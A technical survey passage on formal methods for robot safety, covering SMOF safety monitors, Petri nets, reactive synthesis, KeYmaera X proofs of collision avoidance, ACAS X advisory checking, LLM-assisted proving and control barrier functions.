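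The formulas use computation tree logic, which puts A ("on every path") or E ("on at least one path") before the G ("always") and F ("at some moment") from FRET's formula.

| Formula | Meaning | In the smallest model |
|---|---|---|
| AG(¬cata) | On every path, the state is never catastrophic | v is never 2 |
| EF(s) | At least one path from the start reaches state s | The robot can get to v = 1 |
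| AG(EF(s)) | Wherever the robot has got to, some path still leads to s | After braking to v = 0, the robot can return to v = 1 |

AG(¬cata) is the safety requirement. The other two express permissiveness, which is how much the safety rules leave the robot able to do its work. *Specifying Safety Monitors for Autonomous Systems using Model-checking* used permissiveness to keep a monitor from restricting the robot too much. A monitor that locks the brakes permanently satisfies AG(¬cata), but it makes every moving state unreachable.

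SMOF's basic model contains no description of the robot's tasks. By default, the tool therefore requires AG(EF(s)) for every non-catastrophic state s, a requirement Masson calls universal permissiveness. The weaker alternative, simple permissiveness, requires only EF(s). It allows an intervention from which the robot never recovers, as long as the robot could reach every non-catastrophic state beforehand. Both formulas require that a path to s exists, but do not guarantee that the robot's controller will ever take it.

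### Searching for a set of rules

A strategy assigns zero or more interventions to each warning state. With two interventions available, each warning state has four options (neither, either one alone, or both), so 16 warning states allow 4¹⁶ strategies, or about 4.3 billion. Engineers could write a strategy by hand and check it in NuSMV, but LAAS-CNRS describes this as tedious and error-prone.

SMOF instead uses a branch-and-bound search. It selects interventions for one warning state at a time, building a tree of partial strategies. It calls NuSMV to test whether a branch is still worth exploring and, if not, drops the branch and every strategy that would extend it. This saves a great deal of work because interventions remove transitions, so once a partial strategy has cut the robot off from a state it must be able to reach, adding more interventions will not usually reconnect it.

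The search has three variants. The first lists every satisfactory strategy. The second returns all the minimal strategies, meaning those from which no intervention can be removed without endangering the invariant, plus some that are not minimal. If either of these finds nothing, the model has no solution. The third is usually much faster but can miss solutions, so it may find nothing even when a solution exists. LAAS-CNRS also tried modelling the problem as a game between the monitor and an adversary, but abandoned that version because it performed poorly.

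### A safe stop that strands the robot

Safety and permissiveness can conflict even in a model with only six states, such as the one for the prohibited-zone invariant. The distance d to the zone is 2 if the robot is far away, 1 if it is close and 0 if it is inside. The speed v is 0 if the robot is standing still and 1 if it is moving. The model needs both variables because the robot can move without changing its distance to the zone, for example by driving parallel to the boundary. A further constraint keeps the distance constant while the robot stands still.

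The only intervention is a full stop, which works if d was 2 in the preceding state. SMOF found no solution under its default requirement, although the natural rule is to stop whenever d = 1. Under that rule, the robot comes to a stop close to the zone, so its distance cannot change and the monitor keeps it stopped. Of the four states outside the zone, only this stopped state can be reached from all the others.

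Masson relaxed the requirement to EF(s), and SMOF returned the expected rule. In practice, someone has to move the robot before it can resume work. Masson considers this reasonable, since a controller that has driven the robot up to a prohibited zone has probably malfunctioned.

Relaxing the requirement for every state at once is crude, though, because the user does not learn which states the robot can no longer reach. Masson wrote a diagnosis tool that checks each state separately and then identifies the warning states and interventions that make it unreachable. For the prohibited zone, the tool reported that once the full stop is active at d = 1, the robot cannot reach any state in which it is far from the zone, or the state in which it is moving near the zone.

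### Working inside warning states

The robot needs to drive close to runway lights but not close to prohibited zones. Masson first modelled a single obstacle as a point, with six classes of position across the robot's width and three along its length. These positions, the obstacle's height (low or tall) and whether the robot is moving give at most 72 combinations, of which 16 are warning states.

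The third laser scanner lets the monitor distinguish a lamp from a person, but that was not enough. When a full stop was the only intervention available, SMOF found a safe strategy that halted the robot as soon as any obstacle came close, so the robot would have stopped at the first lamp.

In most models the robot doesn't need to be in a warning state, so the monitor can move it out at once. 4MOB has to work in a warning state, with a lamp beneath its arm and a collision one step away, so it needed an intervention that would block only that step. After several rounds of discussion, Masson and the engineers at Sterela settled on restricting right turns, since the lamps pass on that side. This protected the lamps, and Sterela could implement it reliably.

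With this addition, SMOF returned one safe and permissive strategy. The monitor triggers the full stop in the 14 warning states with a tall obstacle and restricts turning in the two warning states with a low obstacle. The monitor therefore intervenes continuously during a measurement while the robot keeps working.

The strategy depends on several assumptions about the runway:

- Low obstacles do not move. Otherwise no safe strategy could let the robot near them.
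- No vehicles are present, which an operating rule ensures, so the stopping distance allows only for pedestrians walking at about 5 km/h.
- Somebody else is responsible for collisions from behind. Two additional invariants limit reversing and sharp turns.

Height is an imperfect way to recognise a lamp, since a person lying low enough would be mistaken for one. Masson recalls a July 2016 accident in which a Knightscope security robot at a Silicon Valley shopping centre did not detect a toddler who had fallen to the ground, and drove into him.

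### Ninety-four warning states

A single point cannot represent a long wall or two obstacles at once. Masson therefore built a second model with five zones covering the robot and its surroundings. Each zone is either empty or occupied, and for two of them the model also records whether the obstacle is low or tall. With the robot's speed, this makes 144 combinations.

The zones were harder to model than the coordinates. A point that moves by one class at a time must come near the robot before hitting it. Zones don't guarantee this, so Masson had to add constraints that prevent an obstacle from suddenly appearing on the robot. Masson also had to add variables that store earlier states, to prevent lamps from appearing or vanishing while the robot stands still.

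The zone model has 94 warning states, more than in any earlier SMOF case. A model checker can easily handle a model of this size, but two interventions and 94 warning states allow 4⁹⁴ strategies, or about 4 × 10⁵⁶. The search for a superset of the minimal strategies did not finish in a realistic time. The fast search ran for 4 minutes and found no strategy, because it prunes too much when an intervention depends on the preceding state, as the full stop does.

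Masson resolved the case by hand, translating the strategy from the coordinate model into zones. The monitor triggers the full stop if any zone contains a tall or unidentified obstacle, and it restricts right turns if a low obstacle is in either of the two zones where lamps pass. In some states both interventions are active, because a lamp can be closer than the robot's braking distance and the full stop alone would not protect it. NuSMV confirmed that this strategy is safe and universally permissive, so a solution had existed all along and was easy to check once somebody had proposed it.

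The general problem is called state explosion. Each additional yes-or-no variable doubles the number of possible states, so 10 variables give 1,024 and 30 give more than a billion. In SMOF, the number of strategies also explodes. Masson left the problem unsolved and suggested heuristic search, which looks for good candidates without checking every possibility.

Large models also produce rules that are hard to read. A braking-only strategy for the zone model was a list of 82 numbered warning states, each defined elsewhere in the file. Masson used the logic solver z3 to reduce it to a condition with seven alternatives, which an engineer can review and implement directly.

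### Asking for what the robot needs

Sometimes the permissiveness requirement itself is unreasonable. The German company Kuka supplied a factory robot that has an arm on a mobile platform. The robot's hazard analysis yielded 13 invariants, of which a monitor could handle seven. One of them is that the arm must not be extended while the platform is moving above a maximum speed.

The model has three speed classes and two arm positions. If the monitor can only brake, it can keep the robot safe by braking whenever the speed enters the margin. SMOF rejected this rule because the robot could then never drive above the maximum speed with its arm folded, which the invariant allows.

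One remedy is to give the monitor a second intervention that keeps a folded arm from extending. SMOF then found a strategy that brakes if the arm is extended and blocks the arm if it is folded. This strategy preserves every permitted state, but it requires building a reliable arm lock.

The other remedy is to ask whether the robot needs to drive that fast. Masson added a way to list the functions a robot must still be able to perform. For this robot, they are moving slowly, cruising, folding the arm and extending it. SMOF turns each function into a requirement AG(EF(f)), where f describes any state in which the robot performs it. The cruising speed is well below the safety limit, so the functions need their own speed classes. A combined scale of four classes links these to the three speed classes in the safety model.

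With these custom requirements, SMOF accepted both the strategy that only brakes and the one that also blocks the arm. By choosing the first, the designers can avoid the cost of an arm lock and keep the monitor from ever interrupting the arm's work. Dropping the requirement for warning states would have been easier, but it would have failed for 4MOB, which has to work in those states.

Custom requirements do not remove a real conflict. At the prohibited zone, "move" still fails because the robot cannot move after a full stop. The user can now relax the requirement for "move" to EF and keep the full requirement for "stop", which at least makes clear how the monitor restricts the robot. Other options are to require less of a function, such as slow movement instead of cruising, or to drop the function.

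The diagnosis tool helps with the choice. For the Kuka arm, braking ruled out only the unnecessary state. For 4MOB with braking alone, the tool showed that the robot could never move with a lamp beneath its arm, so relaxing the requirement would have defeated the robot's purpose.

### A gripper with no safe rule, and rules that conflict

Another Kuka invariant is that the robot must not tilt a gripped box beyond a certain angle, because the box is open at the top and parts could fall out. The monitor could stop the arm from rotating but had no control over the gripper. SMOF found no safe strategy, even without a permissiveness requirement, because the gripper could close on a box when it was already tilted too far.

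The first solution weakened the invariant so that it applied only outside the storage area, where falling parts would drop from a greater height. The second let the monitor lock the gripper, and SMOF then found a strategy for the original invariant. This strategy stops the arm from rotating further while it holds a box and prevents the gripper from closing while it is tilted.

Masson also developed a method for suggesting such interventions. It starts from an ideal intervention that would remove only the transition to the catastrophic state. Real actuators can rarely be that selective, so the method splits the ideal into simpler interventions that each control one variable. An engineer then removes the impossible ones and adds conditions for inertia. Masson had not yet built a tool for the method and applied it by hand. For the gripper, it produced four candidates, and SMOF found eight strategies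 using them. After a review of the candidates, two remained.

One was the strategy described above. In the other, the robot opened its gripper and dropped the box as soon as the tilt entered the margin. This satisfies the invariant, since the robot is no longer tilting the box, but it violates another invariant against dropping boxes.

SMOF models each invariant separately to keep the models small, so somebody has to check the resulting rules together. A car with one rule to brake when it is too close to the vehicle ahead, and another to accelerate when the vehicle behind is too close, cannot obey both in a queue. Masson's consistency check has three parts:

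1. It combines the models. If two invariants divide the same speed into different classes, a finer common scale links them.
2. It applies each intervention everywhere. A full stop triggered by the collision rules also stops the robot in the prohibited-zone model, so permissiveness needs checking again.
3. It looks for incompatible interventions i and j that are active together, using the formula AG(¬(i ∧ j)).

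NuSMV easily detects a direct contradiction, such as a variable that must rise and fall at once. The user has to list the less obvious conflicting pairs, and the check will miss any left off the list. The strategies for 4MOB's four invariants passed this check.

### Models with clocks and communicating parts

A step in SMOF's models has no fixed duration. Timed automata add clocks to a finite-state model. The clocks all advance at the same rate, and transitions can test or reset them, so the model can directly include a rule such as "stop within 0.2 s of losing communication". Masson cites 2016 work by Aniculaesei and colleagues, who used UPPAAL, a model checker for timed automata, to verify at design time that no collision could occur. The result depended on assumptions about the surroundings, so a monitor checked during operation that those assumptions still held.

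In RoboChart, a notation from the University of York, engineers draw the robot's software as state machines that exchange messages and have time limits. The diagrams resemble UML, but every element has a defined mathematical meaning, so a checker can search them for faults such as deadlock, in which each component waits for another. SMOF's models, by contrast, describe what a monitor can observe and leave out how the robot's software is built.

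### Petri nets built from invariants

SMOF searches for rules that will keep a given system safe. Figat and Pinto start from the invariants alone and construct a model of the permitted behaviour in the form of a Petri net. In a Petri net, transitions move tokens between places, and the distribution of tokens across the places is the state.

The user writes the invariants as formulas about true-or-false variables, and the method converts them into clauses such as "not driving or not recharging". Each variable has two places, one for each value, which share a single token. Each clause also has a place that counts how many of its parts are true, and the clause is violated when this place is empty. A new invariant adds only a few places and transitions, so the net grows linearly with the formulas.

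Figat and Pinto tested the method on the control logic of a lunar rover that can drive, communicate, measure and recharge. The rover may not do anything else while driving or recharging, but it may communicate and measure at the same time. Six of the 16 combinations of these activities satisfy the rules, and these six are exactly the net's observable states.

A second scenario involved driving, recharging and three battery levels. The rover must recharge when the battery is low, must drive when it is high, and may do either in between. Only 4 of the 32 combinations satisfy these rules. The model specifies which activities are allowed at each level but not how fast the battery drains.

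The net stays small because it can pass through forbidden states between observable states. For example, when the rover changes from measuring to driving, one possible sequence starts the driving before it ends the measurement, so both are briefly on, which the invariant forbids. The method treats the whole sequence as one step and guarantees the invariant only at its start and end.

For a safety invariant, this is acceptable only if nothing physical happens between the two switches. Figat and Pinto describe a stricter policy that goes through permitted states whenever such a route exists. Under this policy, the rover would stop measuring, become idle, and then start to drive. They leave the choice of policy to future work.

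They tolerate the intermediate states because avoiding them would require far more transitions. For example, a rule that at least one of ten activities must be on permits 1,023 combinations. Connecting every combination directly to every other would take more than a million transitions, whereas the net needs 20.

### Supervisors that meet their specification and get nowhere

A supervisor decides which of a robot's abilities, such as planning a path or closing a gripper, to use next. Reactive synthesis constructs a supervisor from a specification by treating the task as a game between the supervisor and its environment. The specification is realizable if the supervisor has a strategy that meets the specification's guarantees whatever the environment does within the stated assumptions.

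For specifications in full linear temporal logic, the computation this construction requires can grow doubly exponentially with the length of the formula. Conner, Luzier and colleagues (2026), in *Realizability Is Not Enough*, use a restricted form of the logic called GR(1), for which the growth is singly exponential. Their software turns a description of a robot's abilities into a supervisor that runs on ROS 2, a widely used robot software framework.

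The specification requires the guarantees to hold only if the assumptions hold, so a supervisor can avoid some guarantees by making an assumption false. Suppose that a robot must deliver a parcel, on the assumption that a door opens again and again. If the robot can park where it blocks the door, it can make the assumption false and satisfy the specification without delivering the parcel. Under the rules that Conner and colleagues use, a supervisor that prevents something the environment was supposed to do eventually can escape its duty to make progress, but it must still meet its safety guarantees.

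The study compared ways of writing specifications in four settings: a coffee maker, a river-crossing puzzle, a simulated robot that moves objects, and a quadcopter. Two of the settings had two versions each, making six comparisons. The specifications differed in how they treated retries of failed actions, using two formulations named System-Goal and Fair-Outcome. Some specifications also kept track of actions that still had to be completed.

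Fair-Outcome specifications with this memory could be realizable and still produce supervisors that entered a cycle from which the goal was unreachable. Such a supervisor violates AG(EF(goal)) in SMOF's notation. Only System-Goal without the memory gave executable supervisors in all six comparisons, under both of the study's encodings of the robot's abilities as variables. The encoding with fewer variables usually made synthesis faster but did not reliably lead to smaller supervisors.

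Conner and colleagues therefore added an auditor that checks each finished strategy for deadlocks, cycles that cannot reach the goal, and violations of the supervisor's protocol for starting actions and receiving their results. If the auditor confirms a defect, the software does not build the supervisor. Supervisors with both encodings later flew a real quadcopter.

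## Proving invariants for moving robots with hybrid-system models

With SMOF, engineers calculate each safety margin outside the model. A hybrid-system model combines discrete decisions with continuous motion described by differential equations. It includes the brakes, reaction time and distances, so a proof about it must also show that the margin is sufficient.

### Writing a robot as a program

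*Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) uses models written as hybrid programs, which can contain nondeterministic choices and differential equations as well as ordinary assignments. In the table, α and β are programs, x is a variable, θ is an expression and F is a condition.

| Statement | Effect |
|---|---|
| x := θ | Sets x to the value of θ |
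| x := * | Sets x to any real number |
| ?F | Continues if F holds and otherwise discards the run |
| α; β | Runs α, then β |
| α ∪ β | Runs either α or β |
| α* | Repeats α any number of times, including zero |
| {x′ = θ & F} | Lets x follow the equation for any length of time during which F stays true |

The trolley that rolls towards a wall fits on one line if its controller makes a decision at least every ε seconds:

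((a := −b ∪ (?d > D; a := A)); t := 0; {d′ = −v, v′ = a, t′ = 1 & v ≥ 0 ∧ t ≤ ε})*

In each round, the controller either brakes fully or, if the distance d exceeds a threshold D, accelerates at A. A clock t then starts from zero, and the trolley moves for at most ε seconds before the next round.

When the distance exceeds D, the program doesn't specify which option the controller takes. A proof therefore covers every controller that follows these rules. Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, call such a set of permitted actions a control envelope. They proved that one envelope is safe for a car on a single highway lane, then searched for every state in which either of two neural networks would choose an action outside it.

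Differential dynamic logic is a language for statements about hybrid programs. The box formula [α]G means that G holds after every run of α, and the diamond formula ⟨α⟩G means that G holds after at least one run. The safety claim for the trolley is

d ≥ v²/(2b) → [trolley] d ≥ 0

where "trolley" stands for the program above. The motion may end after any length of time up to ε, so "after every run" includes every moment along the way.

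A box formula ignores runs discarded by a failed test. If every option began with a test and all the tests failed, the formula would hold without covering what the trolley does next. The trolley's program puts no test before braking, so the controller can always choose to brake.

### From a program to arithmetic

The theorem prover KeYmaera and its successor KeYmaera X break a box formula down by following the structure of the program:

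- [α ∪ β]G becomes two claims, [α]G and [β]G.
- [α; β]G becomes [α][β]G.
- [?F]G becomes F → G.
- [x := θ]G becomes G with θ in place of x.

This does not work for a loop, because nobody knows how many rounds it will run. The prover needs a loop invariant, which is an inductive invariant for one round of the loop. For the trolley, it is d ≥ v²/(2b).

The trolley's differential equations have a simple solution, but the solution for a robot moving along a curve contains sines and cosines, and no algorithm can decide every statement about those. The prover can instead use a differential invariant, which is a condition that the motion preserves. It can check this condition from rates of change without solving the equations, much as in Nagumo's condition.

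Suppose a robot's heading is a pair (c, s) and its turning rate is ω. The equations for turning are c′ = −ωs and s′ = ωc. The heading should always have length 1, so that c² + s² = 1. The rate of change of c² + s² is

2c(−ωs) + 2s(ωc) = 0

so the length stays at 1 however sharply the robot turns.

This fact helps to prove the next one. Let x₀ be the robot's x-coordinate at the start of a round, v its current speed and a its acceleration. After t seconds, the following holds:

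|x − x₀| ≤ t(v − at/2)

The right-hand side is the distance the robot has driven, which grows at the rate v. The x-coordinate changes at the rate vc, whose size cannot exceed v because c lies between −1 and 1. Both sides start at zero, so the left side can never exceed the right. The same argument works for the y-coordinate. The robot therefore stays inside a square whose half-width is the distance driven, whatever curve it follows, and a safe distance calculated for a straight line is also safe for curves.

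The remaining statements involve only real numbers, addition, multiplication and comparison. A procedure called quantifier elimination can decide all of them in principle, but its running time grows very quickly with the number of variables.

### The distance a ground robot needs

The robot in the study by Mitsch and colleagues drives forwards along arcs on a flat floor. Its controller follows the dynamic window algorithm, which Dieter Fox, Wolfram Burgard and Sebastian Thrun published in 1997. The algorithm discards every combination of speed and turning rate from which the robot could not stop before the nearest obstacle, then picks the remaining one that is best for reaching the goal. The proof shows that every remaining combination is safe, so it does not need to model the choice among them. The model lets the obstacle be any point, so the proof covers the nearest obstacle too.

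The robot may always brake, and it may stay where it is if it has stopped. It may choose a new curve and accelerate only if its distance from the obstacle exceeds

D = v²/(2b) + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + εv)

The formula describes the worst case, in which the robot accelerates at A and cannot make another decision for ε seconds:

1. In that time it covers εv + Aε²/2.
2. Its speed is then v + Aε, so it needs another (v + Aε)²/(2b) to stop. Multiplied out, this is v²/(2b) + (A/b)(εv + Aε²/2).
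3. Adding the two distances gives D.

A robot moving at 1 m/s, with A = b = 1 m/s² and ε = 0.05 s, travels about 0.05 m while accelerating and 0.55 m while stopping, or 0.60 m in total. With brakes twice as strong, the total would be 0.33 m.

The loop invariant requires only that the distance exceed v²/(2b). Before accelerating, the robot must check that the distance exceeds the larger threshold D, so that it still has enough room to stop at the end of the round.

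To simplify the arithmetic, the model measures distance as the larger of the differences in x and y. This makes the robot overcautious when an obstacle lies diagonally ahead, since it may stay as far away as √2 times the distance D.

A, b and ε remain symbols throughout the proof, so one theorem covers every robot of this type, and a designer can put in the numbers afterwards. The designer can also solve the formula for speed. With 1.25 m of clearance, the example robot may travel at up to 1.48 m/s. At a doorway that leaves 0.25 m, the limit is 0.61 m/s.

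### Who is to blame when obstacles move

If only the robot moves, it is responsible for every collision. Once obstacles can move too, no controller can prevent every collision, so the study proves four safety properties that each divide the responsibility differently.

| Property | What the robot guarantees | What it assumes about obstacles | Who is to blame for a remaining collision |
|---|---|---|---|
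| Static safety | It never touches an obstacle | They never move | Nobody, since none can happen |
| Passive safety | It never touches an obstacle while moving | Their speed never exceeds V | The obstacle that ran into the stopped robot |
| Passive friendly safety | It also stops far enough away for the obstacle to stop | Their speed never exceeds V, they can brake at b_o or more, and they react within τ seconds | The obstacle that had room to stop but did not |
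| Passive orientation safety | While moving, it avoids every obstacle that it could see when it chose its curve | Their speed never exceeds V, and unseen ones keep out of its way | The obstacle that came from outside its field of view |

For passive safety, the worst case is an obstacle that heads straight for the robot at speed V until the robot has stopped. Stopping takes ε + (v + Aε)/b seconds, which is 1.10 s for the example robot. If obstacles move at up to 1 m/s, the safe distance grows by 1.10 m to about 1.70 m. The paper's table lists 0.61 m for this case, but it repeats the figures for fixed obstacles and contradicts the formula. With 1.25 m of clearance, the top speed falls from 1.48 to 0.77 m/s, and at the doorway it falls to about 0.13 m/s.

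A robot that satisfies passive safety can still be dangerous, because it may stop just around a blind corner, where an approaching vehicle can no longer avoid it. Passive friendly safety adds the distance the obstacle needs to react and stop, τV + V²/(2b_o). If the obstacle reacts within half a second and brakes at 1 m/s², this adds another metre, for a total of 2.70 m. The property combines both kinds of formula. It requires that after every run of the robot's program, there is at least one run of the obstacle's program in which the obstacle stops without a collision, although the obstacle does not have to follow that run.

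Passive orientation safety is for robots that cannot see in every direction. Under plain passive safety, an obstacle close behind the robot forces it to stop, even if driving on would take it out of danger. Passive orientation safety removes this obligation, but the robot must be able to stop before it leaves the area it saw when it chose its curve. A robot with a field of view of γ radians leaves that area after driving γr along a curve of radius r. With a 60-degree view and a radius of 0.5 m, that distance is 0.52 m. The example robot needs 0.60 m at 1 m/s, so it may not accelerate along that curve.

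This division of responsibility works only if the others meet their share. Two robots with narrow forward views can drive side by side, each satisfying its own guarantee, and still collide when their paths cross. The property suits places where lanes or other markers keep paths apart.

### Smaller distances and larger errors

The controller described so far can only brake fully or accelerate fully. A refined version tests the acceleration the robot actually wants, and in most cases this simply means replacing A with that value. If the example robot wants to hold its speed among moving obstacles, it needs 1.60 m instead of 1.70 m. With an acceleration of zero, the formula becomes

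v²/(2b) + εv + V(ε + v/b)

These are the robot's braking distance, its reaction distance and the person's walking distance, the same three motion terms as in the protective separation distance of ISO 10218-2. This version of the model omits the terms for sensor reach and position uncertainty because it assumes perfect sensors.

If a braking robot stops before the round ends, the formula gives a wrong answer because it treats the robot as if it then drove backwards. The proof uses a separate formula for this case.

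The square around the robot can also be far too large. A robot that drives at 4 m/s around a circle with a 2 m circumference completes two laps in a second. It never gets more than 0.64 m from where it started, but the original test uses the full 4 m. The refined controller may instead measure how far the obstacle is from the circle.

Sensor and actuator errors increase the distance. Mitsch and colleagues treated each kind of error in a separate theorem, using bounds instead of probabilities. The table applies their formulas to the example robot, with obstacles moving at up to 1 m/s.

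| Imperfection | Change to the formula | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 1.70 m |
| Measured position is wrong by up to 0.1 m | Add 0.1 m | 1.80 m |
| Measured speed is wrong by up to 0.1 m/s | Use a speed 0.1 m/s above the measured one | 1.92 m |
| Brakes may deliver only 80% of the commanded force | Replace b with 0.8b | 2.10 m |

A position error increases the required safe distance only by the size of the error, whereas weak brakes both lengthen the robot's stopping distance and give the obstacle more time to approach. The last theorem assumes the worst combination, in which the robot accelerates on good ground and then has to brake on slippery ground. The theorem about speed errors assumes that the robot can detect when it has stopped.

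Further theorems allow obstacles to change direction at any moment, not just when the robot makes a decision, and allow any number of obstacles, each with its own speed limit. Separate limits let the robot pass closer to a wall than to a pedestrian.

### Proving that the robot arrives

Mitsch and colleagues also proved liveness properties, which they found harder than safety because the surroundings can stop a robot in so many ways. For example, an obstacle could move in front of the robot every time it chose a new path. A liveness theorem has to state which of these behaviours it excludes.

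The simplest theorem concerns a robot on a straight, empty track that has to stop within a distance Δ of a waypoint. Near the waypoint it keeps to an approach speed V_g, which must satisfy

V_g·ε + V_g²/(2b) < 2Δ

The target region must be long enough that the robot cannot drive through it before stopping. At 0.5 m/s, the example robot needs a region longer than 0.15 m. The theorem states that some run reaches the region and that no run overshoots it.

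The liveness proof uses a loop variant, a measure of progress, where a safety proof would use an invariant. If the robot can reach the goal within n rounds, there must be a way to carry out one round after which it can reach the goal within n − 1 rounds.

The theorem requires only that some run reaches the region, so it allows other runs in which the robot never arrives. A stronger version sets a deadline that every run must meet, which restricts when the controller may brake. The deadline must allow time for the robot to reach its approach speed, drive to the region, stop and react once. If the example robot starts at rest 10 m from the region and approaches at 0.5 m/s, this takes about 21 seconds.

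Another theorem states that a robot can get across an intersection where an obstacle may cross its path. This would be false if the obstacle could park in the middle, so the model requires the obstacle to keep moving at some minimum speed. The robot passes in front if it has time and otherwise waits. Any deadline must also allow time for the slowest permitted obstacle to clear the intersection.

KeYmaera carried out 85% of the proof steps automatically, and most of the rest were simple arithmetic rearrangements. The researchers also supplied by hand the loop and differential invariants, which they call crucial, so the percentage overstates how automated the proofs were.

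### Checking the advice that pilots receive

With aircraft, the controller may be far too large for a prover to handle. The US Federal Aviation Administration developed ACAS X to warn pilots of possible collisions and advise them to climb, descend or hold their vertical speed. It aims to prevent near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Its designers used optimisation to compute its core, a table of scores for each possible piece of advice. The table divides the possible situations into more than 29 million regions, and a direct proof would have to consider at least half a trillion cases, according to *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021).

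In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) worked out a safe region for each piece of advice, meaning a set of situations in which following the advice prevents a near-collision. They proved the regions correct in KeYmaera X without including the table in the proof, then compared the regions with the table's recommendations.

For example, if the advice is to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more, the model assumes that the pilot accelerates upwards at no less than a quarter of the acceleration due to gravity until the aircraft reaches that rate. The slowest permitted response follows a curve and then a straight line, and every other permitted response stays on or above this path. The advice is therefore safe if the other aircraft always stays far enough below the path or to the side of it.

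A formula that refers to "every moment along the path" is convenient for a proof but slow to evaluate. The team therefore wrote a second, explicit formula, which splits into cases and needs only simple arithmetic, and proved the two equivalent. Its first attempt had used only the explicit formula, which made the safety proof much harder. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) uses this pair of formulas as a case study in changing a verified model without losing its safety theorem.

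The comparison covered 648 billion combinations of values stored in the table and took about eight days on a cluster of ten computers. The table's advice failed the safety condition in about 15 billion of the 196 billion situations with no earlier advice in force, even though other available advice would have satisfied it.

Most of these cases were less alarming than they sound, because ACAS X often starts with mild advice, to avoid disturbing pilots unnecessarily, and strengthens it later. The team therefore proved a weaker condition, which requires only that some later advice can still prevent a near-collision. Between 32 and 899 million counterexamples remained, depending on the assumed speed and strength of pilots' responses. Not all of these are dangerous, because the conditions are sufficient for safety but not always necessary.

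Some of the advice was plainly bad. In one case, an aircraft was climbing at 1,980 feet per minute towards another that was 4,000 feet away, 600 feet higher and descending at 1,500 feet per minute. If both had continued, the climbing aircraft would have passed about 560 feet above the other. The table's advice was "do not climb". If the pilot had levelled off at once, the two aircraft would have been within about 30 feet of the same height when they met, unless ACAS X changed the advice in time. The developers had found the same fault in simulations and were already correcting it.

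In another case, both aircraft were descending, the upper one faster, and the table's advice to the pilot of the lower one was to maintain the descent. By the time the pilot could act on new advice, neither a steeper descent nor a climb would have avoided the other aircraft. A climb would have worked if it had been the first advice.

Jeannin and colleagues call the comparison a thorough test of the table, not a verification, because they checked only the stored values and ACAS X interpolates between them. They also assumed that both aircraft's positions are known perfectly and that the intruder flies in a straight line. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* drops the straight-flight assumption by using hybrid games, in which the intruder makes its own decisions and the safe regions have to hold whatever it does.

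### How much a computer can prove alone

The ACAS X proof took hundreds of hours of human work, according to *Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners* (2022). That paper's method automatically derives the explicit formula for a safe region from the aircraft's path and the shape of its safety zone. It automates one type of argument, whereas a general-purpose prover has to find invariants for any model.

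The annual ARCH-COMP competition measures progress on the general problem. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Mitsch, Patel and colleagues, 2025) reports that KeYmaera X proved 59 of 141 problems about nonlinear motion without help. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Mitsch, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports that it proved 85 of the same problems a year later. Its results on eight larger case studies from train control, aircraft and ground robots stayed the same, with five proved without help and all eight proved when people supplied a proof script.

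Language models can now write such scripts. In *LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games*, Kabra, Laurent and colleagues (2026) connected OpenAI's GPT-5 to KeYmaera X and gave it five problems that the prover's own automation could not solve. GPT-5 proposes a script, KeYmaera X runs it, and if the proof fails, GPT-5 summarises what it has learned and tries again. It proved all five, with a limit of eight runs and $24 of model calls for each. When given the full record of its failed attempts instead of a summary, it proved only two. One of the problems, about a nuclear power plant's cooling system, had taken a human expert three days.

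In another of the problems, GPT-5 supplied the invariant too. A forest department has to keep populations of predators and prey above minimum levels, but it can release animals only at unpredictable intervals, which may be arbitrarily long. The solution is to release just enough of each to bring both populations to an equilibrium, where they stay constant. The loop invariant is that each population is at or above its minimum and no higher than its equilibrium level, so the department can always reach the equilibrium by adding animals. GPT-5 also found a rarely used rule for proving that the equilibrium persists, and wrote a complete proof of 49 lines.

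A mistake by the language model wastes time but cannot make KeYmaera X accept an invalid step. However, the prover relies on unverified external programs, such as Z3 and Mathematica, for its arithmetic, and a verified replacement is still under development.

In a second experiment, Kabra and colleagues removed some of the starting assumptions from the same five problems and asked for a control policy as well as a proof. The system found a verified policy for four of them.

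## Barrier functions for continuous motion

A barrier function is a function of the system's state that is non-negative on a safe set and whose rate of change shows that the system cannot leave that set. Engineers can use it, like the hybrid-system proofs described so far, to check a controller or a set of permitted actions before the robot runs, but they mostly use it to correct unsafe commands many times a second while the robot is moving.

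### Certificates for a fixed controller

Stephen Prajna and Ali Jadbabaie introduced barrier certificates in 2004 to verify hybrid systems. The controller is already fixed, so the state x simply follows x′ = f(x). An engineer specifies a set of starting states and a set of unsafe states, then looks for a function B with three properties, as summarised by Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*:

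1. B is zero or negative at every starting state.
2. B is positive at every unsafe state.
3. B never increases as the system moves, so dB/dt ≤ 0.

If B starts at or below zero and never increases, the system can't reach a state where B is positive.

For the trolley under full braking, B = v²/(2b) − d is a barrier certificate. It is at most zero wherever the trolley has room to stop, positive beyond the wall, and constant during braking. These three properties correspond to the three proof obligations for an inductive invariant, with B ≤ 0 as the invariant. Most later work reverses the sign and uses h = −B, so the invariant becomes h ≥ 0.

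The third property is too strict for a trolley whose driver can choose its acceleration u. The rate of change of h = d − v²/(2b) is −v − (v/b)u, so to keep h from ever falling, the driver would have to keep u ≤ −b whenever the trolley is moving. That means braking fully even a kilometre from the wall. Ames and colleagues note that an early definition of a control barrier function had this form and was stricter than safety requires.

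### Limiting how fast the margin shrinks

The modern definition lets h fall, but only at a limited rate. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, developed the approach with cars in mind. It applies to systems of the form

x′ = f(x) + g(x)u

where u is the command, f(x) is the motion when the command is zero, and g(x) describes how the command changes that motion. The function h is a control barrier function if, at every state with h ≥ 0, some allowed command satisfies

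dh/dt = ∇h(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −αh(x)

As before, ∇h lists the slopes of h in each variable. The constant α is positive and has units of per second. The general definition replaces αh with any strictly increasing function of h that is zero at zero, but *Robust Control Barrier-Value Functions for Safety-Critical Control* (2021) notes that people often use αh.

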